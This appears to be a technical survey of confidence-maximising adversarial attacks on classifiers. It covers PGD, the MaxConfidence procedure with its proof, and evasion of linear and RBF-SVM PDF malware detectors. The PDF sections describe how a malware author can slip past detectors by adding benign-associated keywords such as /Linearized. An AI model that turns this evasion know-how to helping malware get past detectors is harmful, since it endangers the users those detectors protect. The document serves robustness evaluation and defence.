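# Confidence-maximising adversarial attacks: theory for linear classifiers and extension to deep networks

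## Confidence thresholds and the attacks aimed at them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or emails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes the classifier choose the wrong class. Spam filters were an early target. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes could leave a spam email readable but fool a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks misclassify photographs after changes too faint for people to notice.

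One defence against adversarial attacks is to have the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Many attacks produce wrong answers with low confidence, so the threshold blocks most of those answers. A confidence-maximising attack targets this defence by searching for the change to the input that makes the classifier wrong with the highest possible confidence.

### Logits, softmax and the option to decline

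Most classifiers compute a raw score for every class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that class k with logit z_k gets

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A classifier that distinguishes three handwritten digits, 3, 5 and 8, might give an image of a 3 the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts 3, and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.936. Its wrong-class confidence, the largest probability on any class other than the true one, is 0.047.

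If the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least a threshold t of 0.9, it answers on this image. It declines on a messier 3 with logits 2, 1 and 0, where its confidence is only 0.665. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this rule Softmax Response and describes it as the most popular way of measuring confidence from a classifier's output. The idea of declining to answer is much older than deep networks, and *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

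*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) warns that a round number such as 0.5 may be a poor choice for the threshold t. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set t from data, so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered inputs it would have classified correctly. Rejected inputs often go to a person or a larger model, which costs money, and an attacker can raise that cost by causing more rejections. *JevBreak* (2026) tests a threshold of 0.85 on seven systems. Attacks that failed to steer a decision still pushed confidence below the threshold for between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they hit, enough to flood a review queue.

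In ordinary use, people judge such a classifier by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its accuracy on those inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) sets out both measures. Neither is much use for assessing security until we specify what an attacker may do to the inputs.

### What the attacker may change and know

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence include a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

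Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker brightens one by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone. The L∞ norm of this change is the largest single alteration, 0.4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L1 norm is the sum of the alterations, 0.7. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can alter every pixel at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. According to Biggio and Roli, L2 and L∞ attacks on images look like a slight blur, while L1 attacks look like scattered grains of salt and pepper. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely face such neat limits, but they defend norm budgets on the grounds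 that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

A white-box attacker has access to the whole classifier, including its trained weights. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, and may train a surrogate model, a substitute classifier to study in place of the real one. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they put little value on tests without adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

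Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack moves the input towards one chosen wrong class, for instance from 3 towards 5, while an untargeted attack moves it away from the true class, regardless of which wrong class results.

### Projected gradient ascent

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient ascent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel, and each slope gives the rate at which some quantity rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who wants the quantity to be large moves the pixels uphill and stays within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this procedure for an L∞ budget:

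1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen quantity at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project. Any pixel now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid range goes back to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.
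6. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, with Π for the projection and J for the quantity:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇J(x_old)) ).

Suppose ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. A pixel that starts at its original value of 0.5 and always has a positive slope moves to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then stays there because the projection undoes every further step. Most papers call the method projected gradient descent (PGD), since climbing J is the same as descending −J.

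For a deep network, the attack is not guaranteed to find the best point, because the surface has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same values, with no outliers. They conjecture that attackers who use only gradients will not do much better, but concede that an isolated higher maximum could still exist. This is decent evidence, though their attack maximised the training loss rather than wrong-class confidence.

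The method can also fail badly, because some defences distort or flatten the gradients so that gradient ascent makes no progress even though the harmful inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues give it as a typical reason why off-the-shelf attacks make a weak defence look strong.

### Three things an attacker might want

The procedure works for any quantity with a useful gradient, so the attacker has to pick one. Write x for the input, δ for the change and y for the true class. Three goals are common:

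- A minimum-distance attack seeks the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the predicted class of x + δ is no longer y. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give this definition.
- A loss-maximising attack seeks the largest training loss with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, so this amounts to making the probability of the true class as small as possible, as Stutz and colleagues point out.
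- A maximum-confidence attack seeks the largest value of p_k over all wrong classes k, again with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

With two classes, the loss and the wrong-class confidence rise together, because any probability the true class loses goes to the other class. With three, a higher loss can come with lower confidence in any one wrong class. Suppose an attacker can turn an image of a 3 into either of two altered images. Image A has logits 0, 4 and 4 for the digits 3, 5 and 8, and image B has 1, 4 and 0. On A, the true class gets a probability of only 0.009, a loss of 4.70, but 5 and 8 split the rest and neither reaches 0.5. On B, the true class keeps 0.047, a loss of 3.07, and 5 gets 0.936. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects A, which a loss-maximising attacker would choose, but accepts B, which a maximum-confidence attacker would choose.

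The literature uses the term "maximum-confidence" loosely. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) classifies PGD as a maximum-confidence attack, although people mostly run PGD on the training loss. Even Biggio and Roli, who use the term, define the untargeted objective as a margin, the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. If those scores are logits, the margin is 4 on image A and 3 on image B, so maximising it also selects image A, which the threshold rejects.

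### Stopping at the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for first place, and a minimum-distance attack ends just across it. The earlier example of a clean 3 with logits 4, 1 and 0 can show how a threshold affects such an attack. Suppose that each 0.1 of change lowers the logit for 3 by 1 and raises the logit for 5 by 1, a constant rate like that of a linear classifier, and that the attacker's budget is 0.3.

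| Size of change | Logits for 3, 5, 8 | Predicted class | Confidence | Result at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.936 | correct answer |
| 0.10 | 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.705 | declines |
| 0.15 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 3 and 5 tie | 0.480 | declines |
| 0.20 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 0.705 | declines |
| 0.30 | 1, 4, 0 | 5 | 0.936 | wrong answer |

A minimum-distance attacker stops at a change of just over 0.15, with half the budget unused. Confidence there is about 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the classifier declines to classify the input. This result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Two tied classes cannot both have more than half the probability, so confidence at a boundary is never above 0.5, and any threshold comfortably above that will catch an attack that stops there. In this example, an attacker who keeps going passes the threshold at a change of about 0.27.

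### The argument in *Wild Patterns*

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction because they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. That is a sensible way to study sensitivity, but a spammer or malware author has no interest in finding the smallest change. The attacker will use whichever change gives the most confident wrong answer while keeping the malware working, and a security test should assume this.

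They support this with work by Carlini and Wagner, who broke several defences that had withstood minimally perturbed inputs. One was defensive distillation, a training method whose proponents had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) describes three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation, and proposes high-confidence adversarial examples as a test for future defences.

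The argument so far is convincing, but Biggio and Roli overstate the case when they add that minimally perturbed examples can support guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. If an evaluator records the smallest successful change for each input separately, the accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs whose smallest change exceeds it. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli themselves, make this point in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). They conclude that minimum-distance attacks are the better tool for evaluating robustness, since one run covers every budget.

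They also co-wrote Scionis and colleagues' paper, which uses minimum-distance attacks to show how much the choice of a single budget can distort a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when the budget differed from the usual one.

The two positions are compatible because one applies to classifiers that must always answer and the other to classifiers that may decline. If the classifier must always answer, the minimum distance to the decision boundary is enough to determine whether some change within ε flips the label. If it may decline, it also matters how confident the wrong answer can become beyond the boundary, which the minimum distance doesn't show. Searching for the smallest change that reaches a wrong-class confidence of t would give results for every budget at one threshold, whereas a maximum-confidence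 attack gives results for every threshold at one budget, which is usually what the person setting the threshold needs.

### Reading a success-fail curve

Two rates describe a classifier with a threshold. The success rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it answers correctly with confidence of at least t. The failure rate is the share of attacked inputs that it answers wrongly with confidence of at least t. They describe different sets of inputs and need not add up to 100%. The success-fail curve plots one against the other as t varies, with failure on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical. Here are four points for an invented digit classifier:

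| Threshold t | Success rate | Failure rate, maximum-confidence attack | Failure rate, minimum-distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 45% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 5% | 0% |

The ideal is the top left corner, where the classifier answers every clean image correctly and no attack gets through. Under the maximum-confidence attack, the curve starts far to the right, at 97% success and 70% failure, and moves down and left as t rises. Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers success by 7 points and failure by 50. Raising it further to 0.99 lowers success by another 30 points but failure by only 15. Most operators would stop near 0.9 and accept that one attack in five succeeds.

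The classifier is the same in both columns, but the minimum-distance attack produces a curve close to the left edge, which looks like an almost perfect defence. The attack's 1% consists of images that the classifier already got wrong with high confidence, so they needed no change.

Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature* that the attacker need not know t when attacking one input, provided t is at least 1/2. A single maximum-confidence attack can therefore serve for the whole table. A wrong class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class, so more wrong-class confidence is never worse for the attacker. Below 1/2, it can be worse. At t = 0.35, an altered image with 0.45 on a wrong class and 0.52 on the true one is still classified correctly, while another with 0.40 on a wrong class and 0.30 on each of the others is misclassified with confidence above the threshold.

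An attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the classifier's measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true one. Goodfellow tightens the bound by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each input. If one attack fools the classifier only on the first of two images and another only on the second, each succeeds 50% of the time alone and the pair succeeds 100% of the time. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, he found that an attack of 1,000 steps beat one of 40 steps, and that combining both with random noise was slightly stronger still. He advises researchers who defend a classifier to publish only the curve for the strongest combination.

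This doubt about the search does not arise for linear classifiers. A formula gives the strongest attack when there are two classes, and MaxConfidence extends the approach to more classes by attacking towards each wrong class in turn and keeping the most confident result. Deep networks have no such formula, but most thresholds in use today are applied to them. The theory and experiments on deep networks therefore need to show how much of the linear result still holds, and under what conditions.

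## Malicious PDF files and the two-class linear detector

A PDF file can carry JavaScript, Flash or a whole program, which makes the format a popular way to spread malware. Some detectors classify a PDF as malicious or benign by its internal structure. Keywords such as /OpenAction and /PageLayout label the objects inside the file, and the detector uses only the number of times each keyword appears.

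In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tried to get malicious files past such detectors with the highest possible confidence. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey that Biggio co-wrote, this was the first attack on PDF detectors to treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Earlier attackers had relied on rules of thumb.

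### Why the attacker wants a margin

The detector computes a score g(x) from the keyword counts x. It flags the file as malicious if the score is zero or more and passes it as benign if the score is negative. If the detector has a logit for each class, g is the malicious logit minus the benign one, and the softmax reduces to

p_malicious = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A score of +1 gives a malicious probability of 0.73, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −1 gives 0.27, which is a benign confidence of 0.73.

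As with any confidence threshold, an attack that stops as soon as the score drops below zero fails if the defender moves the cut-off slightly, a weakness Biggio and colleagues point out. For example, a detector that passes only files scoring below −0.5, equivalent to a benign confidence above 0.62, catches a malicious file left at −0.01. The stricter cut-off adds false alarms only for benign files that score between −0.5 and 0.

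The attacker doesn't know how far the defender will move the threshold, and so does best to push the score as low as possible. Biggio and colleagues write the problem as

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original file, d is a distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. The distance should reflect what changes cost the attacker. For a spammer it might be the number of altered words. For a malware author it might be the growth in file size, since a larger file takes longer to transmit and infects fewer machines, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) note in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. They also describe this attacker as giving a worst-case bound on the detector's performance. That is true if the attacker really finds the minimum, and with a linear detector the attacker always can.

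### The best change to a linear score

A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant: g(x) = w·x + b. If the attacker changes x by δ, the new score is

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ.

The second term doesn't depend on x, so the same δ works best on every input. The attacker only needs to make w·δ as negative as the budget ε allows.

Under an L∞ budget, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Feature i contributes w_i δ_i to the score, and the lowest possible contribution is −ε|w_i|. The attacker gets it by moving the feature down by ε if its weight is positive and up by ε if its weight is negative. Over all the features,

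δ = −ε · sign(w), and the lowest score is g(x) − ε‖w‖₁.

Under an L2 budget, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. This is lowest when δ points directly away from w:

δ = −ε · w / ‖w‖₂, and the lowest score is g(x) − ε‖w‖₂.

Under an L1 budget of ε, each unit of change to feature i lowers the score by at most |w_i|. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖_∞.

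All three are cases of the general rule that the best change lowers the score by exactly ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1, measured in the original norm. The dual of Lp is Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L∞ and L1 are each other's duals and L2 is its own. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the L∞ case from this definition in one line.

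Take four features with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5) and a malicious input with a score of +1, which the detector flags with a confidence of 0.73. The three norms of w are 5 (L1), 2.74 (L2) and 2 (L∞). A budget of 0.5 then has these effects:

| Budget norm | Best change δ | Fall in score | New score | Benign confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.82 |
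| L2 | (−0.18, +0.37, −0.09, −0.27) | 1.37 | −0.37 | 0.59 |
| L1 | (0, +0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

### One change for every threshold

With two classes, benign confidence depends only on the score and rises as the score falls. The change that lowers the score most therefore gives the highest benign confidence. The formulas for δ do not include the threshold t, so the same change is optimal whatever threshold the defender chooses.

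The threshold affects only the budget that the attacker needs. A benign confidence of t requires a score of −ln(t / (1 − t)) or lower, so the smallest sufficient budget is

ε(t) = [ g(x) + ln(t / (1 − t)) ] / ‖w‖_q.

In the example, an L∞ attacker reaches the boundary at ε = 1/5 = 0.2. Reaching a benign confidence of 0.80 requires ε = (1 + 1.386)/5 = 0.477, while 0.90 requires 0.64 and 0.99 requires 1.12. A strict confidence threshold can therefore make the attacker move more than five times as far, but along the same straight line. A minimum-distance attacker follows that line too and stops earlier. The two attacks take different directions only when there are more than two classes or the score is nonlinear.

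Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give a condition of the same form for reaching the boundary. For a score w·x without a constant, an attack exists if and only if ε‖w‖_q ≥ |w·x|. They assume only that the probability never falls as the score rises, which covers the logistic function and several alternatives. It also covers the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes. An SVM outputs only a score, which practitioners commonly convert to a probability by fitting a logistic curve.

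Their main concern, which the formula doesn't account for, is that a large enough change may turn the input into a genuine member of the other class, making the classifier's new answer right. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged. If the true score is linear, δ must then be at right angles to the true weights. Suppose that in the example only the first two features matter, with true weights in the proportion 1 to −2. A consistent L2 attacker can then exploit only the other two weights, 0.5 and 1.5, whose combined length is 1.58, and needs a budget of 0.63 instead of 0.37 to reach the boundary. If the detector's weights were exactly proportional to the true ones, no consistent attack would exist.

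### Features that can only go up

A malware author must likewise ensure that the altered file still infects the victim. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding objects is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. Biggio and colleagues therefore allow the attacker only to increase keyword counts, and they measure distance in the L1 norm, which here is the number of keywords added.

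The attacker can only add keywords, which rules out half of the moves in the previous derivation. Keywords with positive weights are no use to the attacker, since adding them makes the file look more malicious. The best attack adds the keyword with the most negative weight until its count reaches whatever cap applies, then moves to the next most negative, continuing until the budget runs out.

Here is an invented detector with four keywords, applied to a file with a score of +2:

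| Keyword | Weight | Room left under the cap | Added with a budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| /Linearized | −0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| /PageLayout | −0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| /Comment | −0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| /JavaScript | +1.2 | 10 | 0 |

The three copies of /Linearized lower the score by 2.4 and the three of /PageLayout by 1.5. The final score is −1.9, which corresponds to a benign confidence of 0.87. Swapping any of the six for a different keyword would leave the score higher. Deleting one /JavaScript would have lowered the score more than any single addition, but the rules forbid it. A larger budget extends this sequence without changing its order, so a single attack still serves for every threshold.

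### The PDF experiment

Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 benign files from the web. They split the files at random into training and test halves, repeated the split five times and averaged the results. They drew about 100 keywords from each training half and capped each keyword's count at 100. They attacked linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary and neural networks with one hidden layer, and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords.

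One attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector. A second knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate model on 100 files that the detector had labelled. The second did only slightly worse.

They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files that went undetected. This is close to a single point on a success-fail curve, where 99.5% of benign files pass.

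Malicious files almost always got past the linear SVM after 5 to 10 added keywords, and the strength of regularisation (the training penalty on large weights) made no difference. As the derivation predicts, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized. Keyword counts were capped at 100 and the attack could add at most 50 keywords, so it could spend all 50 additions on any keyword that started at 50 or below. Other frequent choices were /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout, which occur mainly in legitimate files and are easy to insert. For example, an attacker can raise the /Comment count just by writing comments.

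The result counts heavily against detectors that rely on raw keyword counts, though it comes from a small collection. It is weaker evidence for seeking high confidence than it may appear, because Biggio and colleagues report evasion at only one threshold per detector and don't compare their attack with one that stays close to the decision boundary. The case for a margin therefore rests on their argument about thresholds, which is sufficient for a linear detector.

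The attacker must also build a file that matches the altered counts. Biggio and colleagues consider this straightforward for PDFs, but *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* warns that injected material can change how the file behaves or break the exploit inside it.

The dual norm also shows which weights a defender should avoid. An attacker with an L1 budget gains ε times the largest weight, so a detector with many moderate weights is safer than one with a few large ones. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared SVMs trained with different penalties on their weights, using spam emails and a larger PDF collection. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight performed best as the attacker changed more features. But this penalty leaves few weights at zero, and a detector on a phone runs faster when most weights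 are zero.

They also scored each detector on how evenly it spread its weights, expecting more even weights to mean better security. The score was misleading on the PDF data, because one detector resisted the attack better than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. The score treats every large weight as a weakness, but an attacker who can only add keywords can't exploit the positive ones.

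### Where gradient descent gets stuck

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so an attacker who follows the gradient downhill cannot go wrong. SVMs with curved boundaries have no such guarantee. The usual kind has a radial basis function (RBF) kernel and computes

g(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) + b.

Each x_i is a training file, with y_i = +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and α_i is a weight learned in training. A malicious x_i raises the score of nearby points, and a benign one lowers it. The parameter γ controls how quickly this influence fades with distance. Far from all the training files, every exponential is nearly zero, so the score is nearly flat at b.

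A one-dimensional example shows how this can trap an attacker. One malicious training file is at 0 and one benign file is at 3, each with α = 1, and b = 0.1. The attacker starts at −0.5. With γ = 0.1, the benign file still affects the score there enough to make it fall towards the right, and descent carries the attacker across the boundary. With γ = 1, the slope there depends almost entirely on the malicious file, so descent carries the attacker left, away from both files. The score then levels off at 0.1, where the detector still flags the file, even though moving 2.2 to the right from the start would have crossed the boundary.

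A neural network's output can also flatten when its raw score passes through a final logistic function, as in the networks Biggio and colleagues used. Lowering the raw score from 10 to 9 reduces the output by only 0.00008, so an attack that stops when progress becomes negligible will stop there. In their experiment, the networks appeared much more robust than the SVMs, and the attack stopped after a few steps on most malicious files. They attribute this to flat regions, which makes it an early case of gradient masking. Descending on the raw score easily fixes part of the problem, because the raw score is lowest at the same point as the output, but flattening in the hidden neurons is harder to avoid.

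The RBF SVMs also held out better than the linear ones, though the measured evasion rate is again only a lower bound.

### The mimicry term

To give the search a direction in flat regions, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h).

The sum runs over n benign files that the attacker has collected. The kernel k is 1 when x matches one of these files and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by h. The sum is therefore large where benign files are dense, and λ sets its weight relative to the score. The weighted sum is called a mimicry term, after attacks on network monitors in which malicious packets imitate ordinary traffic.

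The PDF experiments used λ = 500, h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest benign files. With 50 files and k = exp(−d/h), a benign file that differs by 10 keywords contributes 500/50 × e⁻¹ = 3.7 to the term, and one that differs by 30 keywords contributes 0.5. Even where g is flat, the attacker can lower F by moving closer to benign files. In the one-dimensional example, a strong enough pull towards the benign file at 3 moves the attacker back over the malicious peak at 0 and down the other side.

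The mimicry term also keeps the attack out of regions without training data, where an attacker's surrogate model is least reliable.

The mimicry term makes the attack's route less direct, so it takes more changes to reach the same score. In an example with a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the score of a 3 dropped quickly without the term, but the altered image barely resembled a 7. With the term, the score dropped more slowly and the image became a blend of the two digits.

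The PDF results follow the same pattern. The term lowered the evasion rate against linear SVMs, which have no flat regions to escape. It significantly raised the rate against an RBF SVM with γ = 1 when the attacker had perfect knowledge, and it helped the attacker even more against neural networks. But Biggio and colleagues reported in a 2014 chapter that the term brought no significant gain against RBF SVMs when the attacker had only a surrogate. They also noted that it can steer the attacker away from sparsely populated regions that the detector classifies as benign, which hurts the attack most when the budget for changes is small.

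The λ term also puts an attacker who faces a confidence threshold at a disadvantage. The lowest point of F is generally not the lowest point of g, so the attacker ends with less benign confidence than the budget allows. An attacker could sensibly use the term to escape a flat region and then drop it, but Biggio and colleagues keep λ fixed throughout.

### How often descent fails

The PDF experiment leaves open how much of the RBF SVM's apparent security comes from the search. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested this by varying γ. They trained SVMs to tell two digits apart and used plain gradient descent, counting an attack as a success if the label changed within 30 steps. These are some of their results for turning a 1 into a 2 on MNIST:

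| γ | Accuracy on clean images | Attacks that succeeded | Support vectors with an opposite neighbour within 2/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

As γ rises from 0.1 to 0.125, the attack goes from nearly always succeeding to mostly failing, while accuracy hardly changes. The attack's success rate dropped similarly for other pairs of digits and on USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, and more gradually on a spam dataset. By contrast, every attack on linear SVMs succeeded for all the MNIST pairs.

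The last column gives their explanation. Support vectors are the training examples with a non-zero α, the only ones that affect the score, and 2/√γ is a rough measure of how far their influence extends. When the nearest support vector of the other class is beyond that distance, descent gets trapped in the gap between the classes. The one-dimensional example fits this explanation, since its two files are 3 apart and 2/√γ is 6.3 when γ = 0.1 but 2 when γ = 1. However, the measure doesn't reliably predict whether attacks succeed. For turning a 0 into a 1 on USPS with γ = 0.01, every support vector had one from the other class within range, yet only 25.3% of attacks succeeded.

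Han and Rubinstein conclude that a careful choice of γ makes an SVM more robust to gradient descent without reducing accuracy. This holds for the descent they tested, but their next experiment suggests that it may offer little protection against other methods. An SVM for all ten digits computes one score per digit, and descent on the highest score often lowers the second-highest too, so their order doesn't change. They instead followed the gradient of the highest score divided by the second-highest, which favours changes that lower the first relative to the second. On MNIST with γ = 0.5, the share of successful attacks rose from about 24% to 100%, so the original attack had often missed adversarial images that existed.

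The new method was less effective on USPS, where it raised the share from 38.2% to 71.2%. The runner-up's score there was always negative, and a ratio with a negative denominator can mislead the search. The method is useless with two classes, because one score is the negative of the other and their ratio never changes. The 1.5% in the table therefore comes from plain descent alone, and a defender would be unwise to treat it as the detector's true failure rate. Han and Rubinstein also don't report how confident the wrong answers were. Their attack stops once the label changes, so even the linear SVM's 100% is the rate for a detector without a confidence threshold. For the linear SVM, the dual-norm formula gives the extra budget an attack would need to meet any threshold. For the RBF SVM, finding that budget would require running the search again, and the search might get stuck.

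## MaxConfidence and linear classifiers with several classes

With two classes, a linear classifier has one boundary and one best direction for crossing it. A digit classifier has ten classes, so it can mistake a 3 for any of nine other digits. Each mistake needs a different change to the image, and a change that raises the score of one wrong digit may also raise the score of another, splitting the probability between them.

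Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed a procedure called MaxConfidence to handle this in *Evaluation methodology for attacks against confidence thresholding models*, which they submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2019. MaxConfidence is part of CleverHans, a software library of adversarial attacks. According to the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module*, it gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5, provided that its inner optimiser is optimal.

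This guarantee applies to any classifier, but it requires the optimiser to find the best point, which is a demanding condition. For a deep network, there is usually no way to tell whether it has done so. The optimiser can always find the best point for a linear classifier, but this needs a separate proof.

### The procedure

For an input x with true class y, MaxConfidence works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class j.
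2. Run the inner optimiser, which searches the perturbation budget for the input with the largest p_j.
3. Repeat for every other wrong class.
4. Keep the result with the highest wrong-class confidence.

If the attack on an image of a 3 reaches a confidence of 0.71 for the digit 5 and 0.93 for the digit 8, MaxConfidence returns the image classified as an 8.

CleverHans lets the user supply the inner optimiser as a "base attacker". Goodfellow used projected gradient ascent with a random start. The user should also supply the true labels, because a CleverHans attack that receives no label treats the classifier's own prediction as the true class. If the classifier already misclassifies a 3 as a 5, the attack would include 3 among its targets and exclude 5, and the evaluator could miss the error that is easiest to produce.

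### Why separate attacks are enough

The documentation gives no proof of the guarantee, but a short one is available. Let S be the set of all inputs that the attacker may produce from x, including x itself. Let M be the highest wrong-class confidence anywhere in S:

M = max over x′ in S of ( max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′) ).

The order of the two maxima makes no difference, so

M = max over j ≠ y of ( max over x′ in S of p_j(x′) ).

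The inner maximum in the second line is a targeted attack on class j, and the outer maximum selects the best result. Therefore, if the inner optimiser is optimal, MaxConfidence returns an input x* whose wrong-class confidence is exactly M.

Take any threshold t above 1/2, and suppose the classifier misclassifies some input in S with confidence at least t. Then M is at least t. At x*, one wrong class has probability M, which is more than 1/2, so the classifier predicts that class with confidence M. Therefore, if any allowed change causes such an error, x* causes one too.

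Since MaxConfidence succeeds on every input where success is possible, no attack can produce a higher failure rate. The choice of x* does not depend on t, so the same altered inputs are optimal for every threshold above 1/2, and one run gives that whole part of the success-fail curve.

The proof uses only the facts that the classifier's probabilities add up to 1 and that it declines when the largest is below t. It does not depend on weights, gradients or norms, so S could be the set of files that a malware author can make by adding keywords, or the set of rotations of a photograph. The proof does not cover a classifier that declines on some other ground, such as the output of a separate detector, which an attacker would also have to fool.

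A near-optimal inner optimiser gives a near-optimal curve. Suppose the optimiser always comes within η of the largest possible p_j. An input with M of at least t + η then ends up with a wrong-class confidence of at least t, so for thresholds above 1/2

true failure rate at t + η ≤ measured failure rate at t ≤ true failure rate at t.

If η = 0.02, the failure rate measured at a threshold of 0.88 is at least as high as the true rate at 0.90. A defender who knows η can therefore get an upper bound on the true failure rate by shifting the measured curve by η. For most deep networks, however, η is unknown.

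### Thresholds of one half or less

Below 1/2, more wrong-class confidence is not always better for the attacker, so MaxConfidence can keep the worse of two images. Suppose the attacker can produce either of these:

| | True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Result at t = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | correct answer |
| Image 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | wrong answer |

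MaxConfidence selects image 1 because its wrong-class confidence is 0.40, compared with 0.35 for image 2. The classifier labels image 1 correctly, so the evaluator records no failure, although it would have recorded one for image 2.

The documentation requires t > 0.5, while Goodfellow allows t ≥ 1/2. The two conditions differ only at t = 1/2, where the true class and a wrong class can each have probability 0.5 and the predicted class depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

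The problem doesn't arise with two classes, because any probability the wrong class gains comes from the true class. With three or more, it can arise at any threshold below 0.5. Even at t = 0.2, where the classifier in the table never declines, MaxConfidence would keep image 1 and miss the failure on image 2. The threshold can also end up below 0.5 without anyone choosing a low number. For example, Stutz and colleagues set it so that at most 1% of correct answers are rejected, which puts it below 0.5 if 2% of a classifier's correct answers have confidence below 0.5.

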